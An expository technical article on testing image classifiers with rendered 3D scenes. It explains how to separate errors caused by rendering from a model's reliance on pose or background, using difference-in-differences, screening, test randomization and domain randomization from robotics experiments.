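# Randomizing and adapting on rendered images to tell rendering shift from reliance on pose or background

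## Why a failure on a rendered image has two explanations

Researchers test image classifiers on rendered images, which a program computes from a 3D scene, to find out which properties of a scene affect the classifiers' answers. Rendering makes it possible to change only the pose of a chair, for example, while keeping the room and lighting the same, which photography seldom allows. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga et al., 2026), a review of the field, describes this method: the tester varies one property, keeps the rest fixed and attributes any change in performance to that property. The review adds that the conclusion is only as good as the simulation. Most classifiers learn from photographs, so the differences between renders and photographs can also cause errors.

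Suppose a classifier trained on photographs correctly names 90% of upright chairs in photographs, 62% of upright chairs in renders, and 20% of overturned chairs in renders. The classifier may recognize chairs largely by the upright arrangement of back, seat and legs, in which case it would also fail on photographs of overturned chairs. Or it may perform poorly on computer graphics, especially on overturned chairs because they have fewer familiar features to compensate. In that case, it would do almost as well on photographs of overturned chairs as on photographs of upright ones. The three accuracies are consistent with both explanations. Accuracy on photographs of overturned chairs would distinguish between them, but testers usually turn to rendering because they have few such photographs.

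### The terms of the problem

The factor is the scene property whose influence the tester is measuring, here the pose of the chair. Its ordinary values are common in the photographs the model learned from, and its unusual values are rare or absent there. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) made the same distinction in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, when they rendered more than 7 million images of 3D objects with controlled changes in pose, background, size, position and lighting colour. For each factor they chose a "canonical" value that dominated their training images, because natural images also tend to show objects in a few typical settings, such as upright.

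The other properties the renderer needs, such as the direction of the light, the camera lens or the surface texture, are nuisance settings when the test does not concern them. If the test is whether a classifier depends on texture, then texture is the factor and pose becomes a nuisance setting.

Rendering shift is the change in a model's behaviour caused by the image being a render instead of a photograph. *Detection and Pose Estimation of flat, Texture-less Industry Objects on HoloLens* (2024) lists unrealistic materials, physically incorrect light transport and the placement of objects in the scene as sources. Some differences are hard for a person to notice. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a finding that synthetic images vary less than real ones in their fine detail, probably because their textures are poorer. The easiest way to make synthetic images is to render an object and paste it on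 an unrelated photograph. In *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects*, Hodaň (2021) calls the gap between such images and real ones "evident".

Factor reliance means that the model's answer depends on the factor, and would do so on photographs too. It is often a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. For example, the rule "chairs stand on their legs" doesn't lower accuracy on a benchmark full of upright chairs, but it fails on chairs that an earthquake has knocked over.

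The two explanations call for different responses. If the classifier relies on upright poses, its developer should collect or synthesize images of chairs in other poses, or avoid using the classifier where furniture may not be upright. If rendering caused the failure, that work is wasted and the test needs fixing. Wrongly blaming the rendering may be worse, since the developer will then release a classifier with a real defect.

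### Splitting the drop

Write A(d, f) for the model's accuracy in domain d, which is either photograph or render, at factor value f. The factor drop in a domain is the accuracy at ordinary values minus the accuracy at unusual values, in percentage points:

D(d) = A(d, ordinary) − A(d, unusual)

The rendering gap at a factor value is the accuracy that the model loses when renders replace photographs:

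G(f) = A(photograph, f) − A(render, f)

Substituting the second definition into the first gives

D(render) = D(photograph) + [G(unusual) − G(ordinary)]

The tester measures the left-hand side and wants to know the first term on the right. The bracket is the interaction, the extra harm that rendering does at unusual values. If rendering lowers accuracy by the same number of points at every pose, the bracket is zero and the drop on renders equals the drop on photographs, however poor the graphics. If rendering lowers accuracy more on overturned chairs than on upright ones, the drop on renders overstates the classifier's reliance on pose, and the tester cannot learn by how much from measurements at ordinary values.

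In the invented example, accuracy on renders drops by 62 − 20 = 42 points when the chair is overturned. With the chair in its ordinary pose, accuracy is 90 − 62 = 28 points lower on renders than on photographs. How the 42 points divide between reliance on pose and rendering shift depends on the accuracy on photographs of overturned chairs.

| Accuracy on photographs of overturned chairs | Drop on photographs (points) | Interaction (points) |
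|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 42 |
| 70% | 20 | 22 |
| 48% | 42 | 0 |
| 25% | 65 | −23 |

In the last row, the test on renders understates the fault, though testers tend to worry only about false alarms. The classifier recognizes just 25% of overturned chairs in photographs, so it cannot lose another 28 points to rendering, and the interaction becomes negative.

Economists call this subtraction difference-in-differences, and use it to estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a group the policy reached with the change in a group it did not. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, state the condition it needs, parallel trends: without the policy, the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. For the chairs, accuracy on photographs and accuracy on renders must fall equally as the chair tips over. According to *What's Trending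 in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), confounding factors are harmless only if they have "a constant additive effect on the mean outcome". Nothing about neural networks suggests that poor graphics should lower accuracy by the same amount in every pose.

What counts as a constant effect of rendering depends on the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains that statisticians can define the absence of an interaction between two treatments by differences, ratios or odds, and these definitions disagree. If rendering always lowers accuracy by 28 points, the missing accuracy is 48%. If rendering always removes the same proportion of correct answers, the missing accuracy is 20 × 90/62, or about 29%. If rendering always divides the odds of a correct answer by the same number, the missing accuracy is about 58%. Rohrer and Arslan warn in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*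 that interactions can appear or disappear with the choice of scale, especially when the scale is bounded, as accuracy is. A tester who subtracts should therefore say which scale the subtraction assumes.

Measured accuracies give some reason to doubt the additive version. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rotated and rescaled the same rendered objects. For most of their 38 networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under rotation alone and rescaling alone. The experiment combined two scene properties and kept the rendering constant, so it is only suggestive about how rendering combines with pose.

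### How large the interaction is in practice

Checks of rendering quality mostly measure the gap at ordinary values. *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016) compared the same object trackers on real driving videos and on virtual copies of them. The main tracking score differed by less than 0.5% on average. The paper inferred that similar causes are likely to have similar effects in the real and the virtual world. This is plausible, but it amounts to assuming that the interaction is small, because comparing an ordinary street with a faithful copy measures G(ordinary) and not G(unusual).

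The gap at ordinary values also varies between objects, even in sign, so an average over objects can hide it. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, a software framework for testing vision models on renders, placed objects in easy poses on a white background and compared a standard classifier's accuracy on these renders with its accuracy on photographs of the same classes. Accuracy on bowls fell from 84% on photographs to 17.5% on renders. Accuracy on bananas rose from 82% to 96.8%, presumably because a lone banana on white is easier to classify than a banana in a kitchen.

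Measuring the interaction itself requires photographs at unusual values, which few studies have. Abbas and Deny made a partial attempt. They rendered 17 objects, including several chairs, and found that accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average when the objects left their upright pose. They then tested the networks on frames from videos that people filmed while walking around real objects, and accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on a set of mostly conventional photographs. The interaction would account for about 24 of the 29.5 points if the renders and the videos covered the same poses, but they do not. Someone who walks around a chair films its back and sides but never sees it upside down, and Abbas and Deny more or less concede this when they note that the videos may miss many of the views they could render. Their result therefore leaves both explanations open.

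*PoseExaminer* (2023) provides a better-matched comparison, using models that estimate the pose of a human body. It removed the people from real images, filled in the background, and rendered human figures in the same poses with similar-looking clothes. On a set of common actions, one model's average error in locating the joints was 96.9 millimetres on the real images and 93.9 on the synthetic ones, and another's was 82.0 and 79.6. Performance on real and synthetic images was also similar for dancers in extreme poses. The rendering gap was small for both common and extreme poses, so the interaction between rendering and pose was small too. The conditions were favourable because the backgrounds came from the original images, and the result does not carry over to a plain 3D chair pasted on a stock photograph.

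Leclerc and colleagues took ten renders of each object, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt the scenes in a real room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose surfaces are hard to simulate. Most failures on renders therefore also occurred on photographs, but a tester who sees a single failed render of a hammer can't be confident that the classifier would also fail on a photograph.

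When photographs are missing, comparing a classifier with human observers can only partly show whether the synthetic images caused a failure. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested objects in unusual company, such as a toaster beside a giraffe, using images from a generative model, not a 3D renderer. A fine-tuned classifier's drop for atypical company was 5.5 points on photographs and 22.2 on the synthetic images, though the synthetic set also contained stranger combinations. To check whether the images were to blame, the study also asked people to list the objects they saw. From scenes that varied only the background to scenes of objects that never occur together in the training photographs, the share of main objects identified fell by 1.0 point for people and 31.0 points for the classifier. The objects were therefore still recognizable, but synthetic texture may make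 unusual company harder for a classifier even if it doesn't for people. A training result from the same study gives a stronger hint about the cause. When the training images included objects cut from photographs and pasted into other photographs, the drop on synthetic images shrank from 22.2 to 4.3 points. That training contained no generated images, so reliance on context probably caused most of the original drop.

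### Two remedies and what each assumes

Randomization deals with rendering shift by varying the render settings. It began in robotics as domain randomization, which trains a model on renders whose nuisance settings are drawn at random from wide ranges. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) varied settings including textures, lights, camera position and image noise. The hope is that the model will then handle a real image as one more variation. In test randomization, the tester leaves the model unchanged and draws the settings at random for the test renders. If the classifier's accuracy falls by a similar amount on overturned chairs under every lamp, lens and fabric, the failure is unlikely to come from any of them. Both methods assume that the shift lies within the range of settings drawn. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states this for training as P(φ_real)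 > 0, where φ_real is the real world's settings and P is the distribution of the random draws. The assumption fails for anything that all the renders share, such as a crude 3D model or a simplified treatment of reflected light. Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that wide variation does not guarantee coverage of real conditions. The range can also be too wide for an unchanged model. When Leclerc and colleagues put animal-skin textures on household objects, accuracy on images that the classifier had previously got right fell by 90 to 95%. Randomizing texture that much would leave almost no correct answers, so an effect of pose would be hard to detect.

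Adaptation tries to remove the shift by changing the trained model, or the input images, so that the model handles renders better. The tester adapts using only renders at ordinary factor values, such as upright chairs, then measures accuracy on new renders at ordinary and unusual values. If the classifier now recognizes 88% of upright renders and 85% of overturned ones, the earlier failures came mostly from the rendering. If accuracy on overturned chairs stays near 20%, pose is the likelier cause. This reasoning assumes that what the model learns about renders from upright chairs carries over to overturned ones, so that the interaction shrinks along with the ordinary gap. It also assumes that the adapted model relies on pose exactly as much as the original did, since otherwise the test measures a different classifier from the one in question. The second assumption is more fragile, because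 further training on upright chairs alone can make the model rely more on uprightness. When Ibrahim and colleagues adapted eleven models on renders at canonical values, the remaining pose drop depended partly on the method. It averaged 42.0 points after they retrained only a new final layer and 50.0 after they retrained the whole network, although retraining the whole network raised accuracy at the canonical values.

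## Preparing the test renders: ordinary values, object checks and randomized settings

Before testing a classifier on unusual renders, such as overturned chairs, the tester has to choose the factor to vary, find its ordinary values in the training photographs, list the nuisance settings, divide the 3D objects into adaptation and test groups, and measure accuracy at ordinary values. A well-known early test illustrates most of these steps, though it left some out. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, took 3D models of 30 objects found near roads, such as a school bus and a park bench, and made three million renders of each in random poses. They tested Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the renders correctly. It scored 0.29% on the jeep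 and 49.88% on the umbrella. How much of this failure is due to pose depends on how the test was prepared.

### Finding the ordinary values

"Pose" is too loose a name for a factor, because a chair can turn about a vertical axis (yaw), tip forwards or backwards (pitch) or lean to one side (roll). People photograph chairs from many sides but almost never upside down, so an angle that is ordinary for yaw may be very unusual for pitch.

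The training photographs determine which poses are ordinary, and for ImageNet much of the measuring has already been done. *ImageNet3D* (2024) provides human-annotated 3D poses for photographs of objects in 200 rigid classes, so a tester can count how often each angle occurs. *Ultimate3D* (2026), which trains language models to judge camera angles, reports that real photographs are strongly biased towards frontal, eye-level views. It therefore builds a balanced set of questions from the annotated photographs, and models without the special training answered "Front" to most questions about orientation.

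Ordinary values also differ between classes. According to *Attribute Descent* (2022), photographers usually hold the camera level with an aeroplane, a bus or a skateboard, but above or below a knife. A tester who renders every object at eye level therefore mixes ordinary views, such as that of the bus, with unusual ones, such as that of the knife. Angles can also be uneven within a single class. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) found that some viewing directions are clearly more common than others in two standard collections of car photographs.

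When no one has annotated a class, using the classifier's own successes to define the ordinary pose can exaggerate the effect of pose, because the best of several attempts benefits from luck. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large library of 3D objects, rendered each object from 12 random orientations. It compared accuracy on a random render with the share of objects that a model recognized in at least one of the 12, which it took to represent a canonical pose. A model that is right on 10% of renders, independently of pose, would recognize 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% of objects at least once. The gap of 62 points would look like a large effect of pose where there is none.

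Unusual values need checking too. Alcorn and colleagues sampled poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified and searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same class for similar images. They measured similarity by the internal features of AlexNet, an older classifier, found no photographs that resembled the renders, and concluded that the poses lay outside the training distribution. This is plausible for a school bus on its roof, but rendering shift could also make a render's features unlike those of any photograph. Running the same search on renders in ordinary poses would help separate the two explanations. If upright renders match upright photographs, the lack of matches for overturned ones probably reflects pose.

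Some objects look almost the same in any pose. When Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random search with three soccer balls, Inception-v3 was wrong on only 4 to 5% of renders. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) left out symmetrical objects such as balls, and objects with no clear upright pose, such as pens. ImageNet3D leaves out oscilloscopes because people nearly always photograph them from the front, which makes estimating their pose trivial. A factor test might want to keep them, since that narrow range of views makes them good candidates for finding reliance on viewpoint.

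### Nuisance settings, and when the camera is not one of them

A renderer needs a value for everything in the scene, so there are more nuisance settings than one might expect. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point. It provides 2,618 3D models in 560 ImageNet classes and a program that renders them under nine adjustable settings. The table shows the ranges used in *MAPS* and what each setting becomes when object pose is the factor.

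| Setting | Range in MAPS | In a test of object pose |
|---|---|---|
| Camera azimuth (direction around the object) | full circle | overlaps with the factor |
| Camera elevation | 0° to 180° | overlaps with the factor |
| Camera roll | full circle | overlaps with the factor |
| Camera distance | 1 to 8, for objects of radius 0.5 | nuisance, but changes apparent size |
| Light azimuth and elevation | full circle; 0° to 180° | nuisance |
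| Light power | 0.1 to 1 | nuisance |
| Background hue and saturation | all hues; 0 to 1 | nuisance |

The camera angles overlap with pose because a camera records only how it and the object are turned relative to each other. Suppose the object sits at the origin and the camera points at it from distance r. If R_o is the rotation of the object and R_c the rotation of the camera, a point x on the object appears to the camera at

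R_c⁻¹ R_o x − (0, 0, r)

The chair's outline depends on the two rotations only through their product, so turning the chair over produces the same outline as turning the camera over. The images differ only in the light and background, which stay fixed in the room. If the tester draws the camera's rotation at random from all possible rotations and renders the chair on a plain background with even light, upright and overturned chairs yield the same distribution of images. The factor drop will then be zero for every classifier, even one that recognizes only upright chairs.

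Measurements agree with the algebra. *PUG* (2023), a set of images made with a video-game engine, includes 724 three-dimensional objects from 151 ImageNet classes, with separate tests for turning the camera and turning the object. For yaw, where both tests used the same six angles, ResNet-50 (another standard ImageNet classifier) was right on 38.1% of images when the camera moved and 38.0% when the object did. For roll, the figures were 26.9% and 22.9%. The difference may be larger because rolling the camera tilts the whole scene, while rolling the object leaves the horizon level.

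Whether an object is easier to recognize when the background tilts with it depends on the network. Abbas and Deny rotated objects in the plane of the image, either against a level background or together with it. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed level, while the best ones, which had trained on far larger collections of images, did better when it turned with the object, apparently because a sideways tractor in a level field is an odd combination. So if the renders have real backgrounds, rolling the camera and rolling the object are different tests, and the tester should decide which one to vary.

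A sensible rule for pose tests is to draw the camera's position at random only from the range of ordinary views for the class, perhaps 15° either side of the usual elevation. Apparent size also needs to be controlled. Galella and colleagues found that camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences on all 20 classifiers they tested, while lighting mattered less. Alcorn and colleagues found that changing the area of an object's bounding box by 5.4% could be enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A standing lamp seen from the side fills much more of the frame than the same lamp pointing at the camera, so changing its pose also changes its apparent size. Moving the camera to keep the bounding box constant removes that difference, but the new view still hides parts of the lamp.

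Nuisance settings must also match across the conditions a tester compares. In PUG, the images for pose, size and texture share a plain background, a salt flat, but the images that vary the colour of the light are set in an opera house. ResNet-50 scored 13.6% on the lighting images and 35.7% on the size images, and all eleven models scored lowest on lighting. Because the scene changed along with the light, these results can't show whether the coloured light or the opera house made the images hard.

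When background is the factor being tested, clutter can confound the comparison. Leclerc and colleagues rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments and found the highest accuracy among skies, fields and mountains and the lowest among indoor scenes, buildings and cities. Reliance on familiar surroundings would predict the reverse. The environments with the best results were plain, and accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. Comparing kitchens with mountain meadows would therefore compare clutter as much as context, so ordinary and unusual backgrounds should be about equally busy.

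### Dividing the 3D objects

Adaptation, which later sections describe, uses some renders to adjust the classifier before the test. The tester must choose the 3D objects for adaptation beforehand and should split the renders by object, not by image. An experiment by Alcorn and colleagues shows why. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 renders in poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. They trained an AlexNet on the ImageNet training photographs plus these renders, which they labeled as 30 extra classes. Then they tested it on random poses, counting either the original class or the new one as correct. They also tested it on seven held-out objects, which were new 3D models from classes that the 30 already covered.

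| Median error on random poses | Standard AlexNet | AlexNet trained with the extra renders |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

The results on held-out objects show that the problem with pose remained after training, at least for 3D models the network had never seen. A tester who had only made fresh renders of the 30 training objects would have concluded that training had nearly cured it. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the network did well on those 30 objects because all the extra renders had the same grey background. The network could use the grey to tell that an image belonged to one of the 30 new classes, and may then have needed only some feature other than shape to pick the right one. They also suspect that many more 3D objects would have helped, but they had no large, good-quality collection to test this.

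Something similar can happen when adaptation uses only ordinary poses. Suppose the adaptation set contains one red plastic chair, always upright. The model may learn to recognize that chair by its red plastic, and will then recognize it upside down too. The factor drop will shrink because the model has memorized an object, so the smaller drop isn't evidence of how the original classifier treats overturned chairs. The model has no such memory of a chair it has never seen.

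Galella and colleagues found that some downloaded files contained several objects, such as a set of chairs, which they separated into individual entries. Chairs from one file probably share materials and a modeller's habits, so they belong in the same group. Objects can also be scarce. Half of the classes in MAPS have four 3D models or fewer, and Alcorn and colleagues had to find their seven held-out objects separately. With so few objects, a tester can run the procedure twice, swapping the two groups the second time, so that every object is used once for testing.

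### Accuracy at ordinary values comes first

If a classifier fails on upright chairs, its failure on overturned ones doesn't show whether it relies on pose. To avoid this problem, Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 whose renders could pass for photographs and that Inception-v3 recognized with high confidence. They rendered each object in 36 views common in ImageNet, using twelve yaw angles at each of three distances. Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.23% of these renders, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs.

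The comparison favors the renders more than it appears to, because the 36 views were part of the evaluation used to choose the 30 objects. It shows that renders of these objects were not a serious obstacle in common views, but it cannot show that renders in general are as easy to classify as photographs. In a separate, more informative check, the same team removed objects from 56 real photographs and rendered similar 3D models into the gaps in matching poses. Inception-v3 gave the same top answer for the photograph and the render in 71.43% of pairs.

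Turning the objects explains only part of the fall from 83.23% to 3.09%. The 36 common views had a white background, while the random views had a grey one. The random views also placed the object anywhere in the frame and up to 28 units from the camera, whereas the common views were at 4, 6 and 8 units. Alcorn and colleagues later took renders that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one quantity at a time to a random value. The median failure rate was 83% for pitch, 81% for roll and 69% for yaw, but also 81% for distance. Much of the failure in the main experiment may therefore be due to objects appearing small, which would need a separate test.

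Low accuracy also makes it hard to measure the effect of nuisance settings. Alcorn and colleagues rendered everything under bright, medium and dark light and took, for each object, the largest difference in accuracy between two light levels. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points, and they concluded that changing the light would not alter their finding about pose. That conclusion holds because accuracy was close to zero at every light level. But the 2.29 points are weak evidence about whether light matters to the classifier. When accuracy is about 3%, a change in light can't lower it by more than about 3 points, so a difference of 2.29 is large in proportion. The wrong answers also changed with the light: for the median object, only 47.1% of the 50 most frequent labels were common to all three light levels. To find out what light does, the tester should vary it at ordinary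 poses, where accuracy has room to fall.

A finer measurement also helps when accuracy is near zero. Galella and colleagues record the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, but it still changes when every answer is wrong, so it can show an effect of light that accuracy doesn't.

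As with the bowl and the banana in the previous section, baselines can differ greatly between other objects. The classifier that Leclerc and colleagues tested was more accurate on renders than on photographs of lemons (100% against 76%) and drills (63.3% against 40.0%), but much less accurate on renders of mugs (13.4% against 42.0%). Accuracy on a mug that starts at 13.4% can fall by at most 13.4 points when the tester turns it over, so averaging the mug with the banana lowers the factor drop for a reason unrelated to pose. Testers should therefore report each object's baseline next to its drop and treat objects with a very low baseline separately.

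#### What screening does to the result

Researchers usually discard these objects, though their rules vary in strictness. Abbas and Deny kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognized in more than 90% of renders within 10° of upright. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) dropped objects with fewer than 10% of renders classified correctly, and also objects for which no single class clearly led the predictions. It ended up with 14,789 test objects from a library of 46,207. Galella and colleagues used a much looser rule. For each 3D model, an automatic search varied the nine settings until one of three reference classifiers recognized the object in a single render. The search failed for only five of the 2,618 models, mostly long, thin objects such as trains and a chain, and these were recognized after the camera was moved closer.

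Strict screening selects objects that the classifier recognizes well, so the resulting drop describes familiar, well-modelled objects and may not hold for the rest of the class. Screening can also inflate the baseline. Suppose the tester makes ten renders of each upright chair and keeps the chairs that Inception-v3 classifies correctly in at least nine. A chair that it recognizes 70% of the time will pass about 15% of the time by luck. If the tester then uses the same ten renders as the baseline, that chair starts at 90% or more, and its accuracy will fall by about 20 points on average in a fresh set of renders, even upright ones. Screening on one set of renders and measuring the baseline on another avoids this error with little extra work.

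Screening with one classifier also distorts comparisons between classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues chose objects that EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, recognized upright, and chose about half of their unusual poses because it failed on them. They acknowledge that this could bias the test against neural networks, so they left EfficientNet out of the comparison and reported results separately for the unusual poses it had got right. On those poses, the best of the other pure vision networks still reached only 82%, compared with nearly 100% for people.

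The same study also shows how to check renders at unusual values. An object that is clear when upright can be unrecognizable from another angle. Abbas and Deny mention a hammerhead shark seen from an angle that hides the hammer, which a person would also get wrong. In Ollikka and colleagues' test, people with unlimited time to choose between two labels for each rotated object were correct in 98.9% of cases. On the same images, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, reached 97.7%, while the best pure vision network reached 70.1%. Since the renders contained enough information for people and for one model, ambiguity cannot explain the other models' failures, though rendering shift still could.

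### Settings that the classifier depends on

Some settings that look like nuisances turn out to be cues, and texture is the clearest case. When Leclerc and colleagues gave household objects animal skins, the classifier lost nearly all its correct answers with each of the seven skins. Its new answers mostly matched the skin, not the shape. The pitcher was an exception, which the classifier most often called a vase. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape.

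An object's contents can also change the prediction, though few testers would think to list them among the nuisance settings. Leclerc and colleagues filled their mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee and rendered it from viewpoints that showed the inside. The prediction stayed the same for every mixture in only 20.7% of viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while water or milk shifted its answers towards "bucket", "cup" or "pill bottle".

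If a classifier depends on texture, randomizing texture during a test of pose changes two cues at once. Suppose a chair's wood grain is what lets the classifier recognize it upside down. With a random pattern in place of the wood, accuracy on overturned chairs falls, and the tester blames pose for a drop caused by the change in texture. The tester can also miss a real effect of pose if, as with the animal skins, accuracy falls so far that the effect can't show. A short pilot at ordinary poses can settle whether to randomize a setting. If accuracy holds up under the random draws, the setting can stay in the list. If accuracy drops sharply, the tester can keep each object's own texture, choose among textures that the class really has, such as wood, steel and fabric for chairs, or make texture a second factor and measure the effect of pose separately for each texture.

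Settings can also cause errors only in combination. Leclerc and colleagues varied the size of an orange and its background at the same time. The classifier was generally accurate when the orange appeared at twice its normal size, but failed at that size in one brightly lit mountain scene. A tester who changes one setting at a time from a fixed default, as PUG does for its 88,328 ImageNet-style images, would miss this unless the default was the mountain scene. Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible, because nine settings with ten values each make a billion images per object, and this is the practical reason to draw all the settings together at random.

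### Test randomization

For test randomization, the tester chooses a range for each nuisance setting and draws K combinations, θ₁ to θ_K, each of which fixes the light, the background, the distance and everything else on the list. The tester then renders each object under the same K combinations at both the ordinary and the unusual factor value.

Galella and colleagues drew their combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into as many slices as there are draws, takes one value from each slice, and shuffles the values independently for each setting. Even a modest number of draws then covers the whole range of every setting, which purely random draws may not do. The team used 5,000 renders per object because they also wanted to estimate the effect of each setting. A test of one factor can use far fewer.

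Let y_i(f, θ) be 1 if the classifier is right on object i at factor value f under settings θ, and 0 if it is wrong. With N test objects, the accuracy and the factor drop under draw k are

A_k(f) = (1/N) Σ_i y_i(f, θ_k)

D_k = A_k(ordinary) − A_k(unusual)

The tester reports the mean and standard deviation of D_k over the K draws, and the share of objects on which the classifier fails at the unusual value in every draw. An invented example with 50 chairs and five draws continues the previous section's example, where accuracy on renders was 62% for upright chairs and 20% for overturned ones.

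| Draw | Upright | Overturned | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 24% | 46 |
| 2 | 66% | 22% | 44 |
| 3 | 64% | 22% | 42 |
| 4 | 58% | 18% | 40 |
| 5 | 52% | 14% | 38 |
| Mean | 62% | 20% | 42 |
| Standard deviation | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

A dim lamp or a busy background tends to hurt results on upright and overturned chairs alike, so reusing the same draws for both lets the subtraction remove the shared effect. The drop in the table has a standard deviation of only 3.2 points across draws. If the tester had drawn fresh settings for the overturned chairs, it would have been about √(7.1² + 4.0²) = 8.1 points. Pairing therefore gives narrower confidence intervals from the same number of renders.

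The mean and the standard deviation do not show whether the same chairs fail each time. In the table, the classifier gives 50 correct answers on overturned chairs across the five draws. It might recognize the same dozen chairs most of the time and never recognize the other 38. In that case, 76% of the chairs fail in all five draws because of something that does not vary between draws, and pose is the obvious candidate. Or it might recognize each of the 50 chairs exactly once. In that case, every chair is recognizable under some settings, so the failures depend at least partly on how the chairs were rendered.

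Five draws are too few to distinguish these cases reliably. If the classifier had an independent 20% chance of recognizing a chair in each overturned render, it would miss about 33% of chairs (0.8⁵) in all five draws by chance. With 20 draws, the figure is about 1%. The count should also leave out chairs that the classifier seldom recognizes even when they are upright, since it fails on them in every pose.

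More draws cannot remove a shift that every render shares. Averaging over θ cancels only the effects of whatever varies with θ, and pairing cancels only effects that harm both factor values equally. Suppose the chair models have detailed fabric on top of the seats but flat grey undersides. This flaw is hidden in upright renders but visible in overturned ones, whatever the lamp, background or distance. The classifier then fails on overturned chairs in all K draws, with a small standard deviation and a high share of persistent failures, just as it would if it depended on upright poses. It might still do well on photographs of real overturned chairs, which have webbing and screws underneath.

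The flat underside adds to the interaction between rendering and pose described in the previous section, and a small standard deviation shows only that this interaction is about the same in every draw. The tester can randomize some of the properties that all draws share, for example by using several 3D models per class from different makers, or a second rendering program. Leclerc and colleagues built their software so that users can replace its standard renderer with one that simulates light more accurately. If a failure persists with the second renderer, the first renderer's peculiarities did not cause it. But both renderers would draw the same flat grey underside, because they work from the same 3D model.

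## Training on randomized renders: what robotics experiments found

Test randomization doesn't change the classifier, so it can't help one that performs poorly on all kinds of renders. Roboticists faced the same gap in the opposite direction, because they trained networks on simulated images, which were easy to produce, and the networks failed on images from real cameras. They used domain randomization to address this, and their experiments supply most of the evidence on which nuisance settings are worth varying and how widely.

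### The algorithm

Let s be the part of the scene that fixes the right answer, such as which object is on the table and where it stands. Let θ be the nuisance settings, as in the previous section. The designer chooses a distribution P for θ, often uniform over a range for each setting. At each training step, the program draws a scene and a θ, renders the image R(s, θ), reads the right answer y(s) from the scene file, and adjusts the network's weights w to reduce its error. Over many steps this minimizes the expected loss

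L(w) = E_θ∼P E_s [ ℓ( f_w(R(s, θ)), y(s) ) ]

where f_w is the network and ℓ is its error on one image. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the objective in essentially this form. Labels come free with the scene, so extra training images cost only computing time.

According to *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021), this training encourages a network to ignore θ, provided that the right answer does not depend on θ. To see why for squared error, suppose the right answer is y(s) and the network's answer is g(s) + h(θ), where h averages zero over the draws. Because the program draws θ independently of s, the average squared error is E[(g(s) − y(s))²] + E[h(θ)²]. Any response to θ adds to the error, so training shrinks h.

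As section one explained, a real image can pass for one more variation only if the real settings lie within the range of the draws. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that this is not enough if P places almost no probability near the true settings. This is normal when there are many settings. Suppose P spreads each of ten settings over a range ten times as wide as the one in the robot's workplace. Then only one draw in ten billion falls within the real range on all ten. The network has almost never seen a realistic image, so its success on real images must come mostly from having stopped responding to the settings.

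### Locating blocks on a table

Josh Tobin and colleagues ran the best-known early test, in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Their network took one camera image of a table and predicted the 3D position of an object on it. They trained a separate network for each of eight geometric shapes, such as a cone or a hexagonal prism. The renderer was crude. Every surface, including the target object's, had a random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern, so the network could identify the target only by its shape and size. Each scene held up to ten other objects as distractors, and the camera sat at a random point in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around its approximate real position.

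They tested the networks on 480 webcam photographs, which showed the shapes alone, among distractors or partly hidden. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so randomization narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but did not close it. The accuracy was still good enough for grasping. Using two of the most accurate networks, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials.

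The team then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the average error on photographs, in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Image noise made almost no difference. Randomizing the camera position helped a little, though the errors varied so much between images that the gain is uncertain. Leaving distractors out of the training renders did no harm when the photographs had none, but quadrupled the error when they did. So the value of randomizing a setting depends on whether that setting varies in the test images, a pattern that recurs in later experiments.

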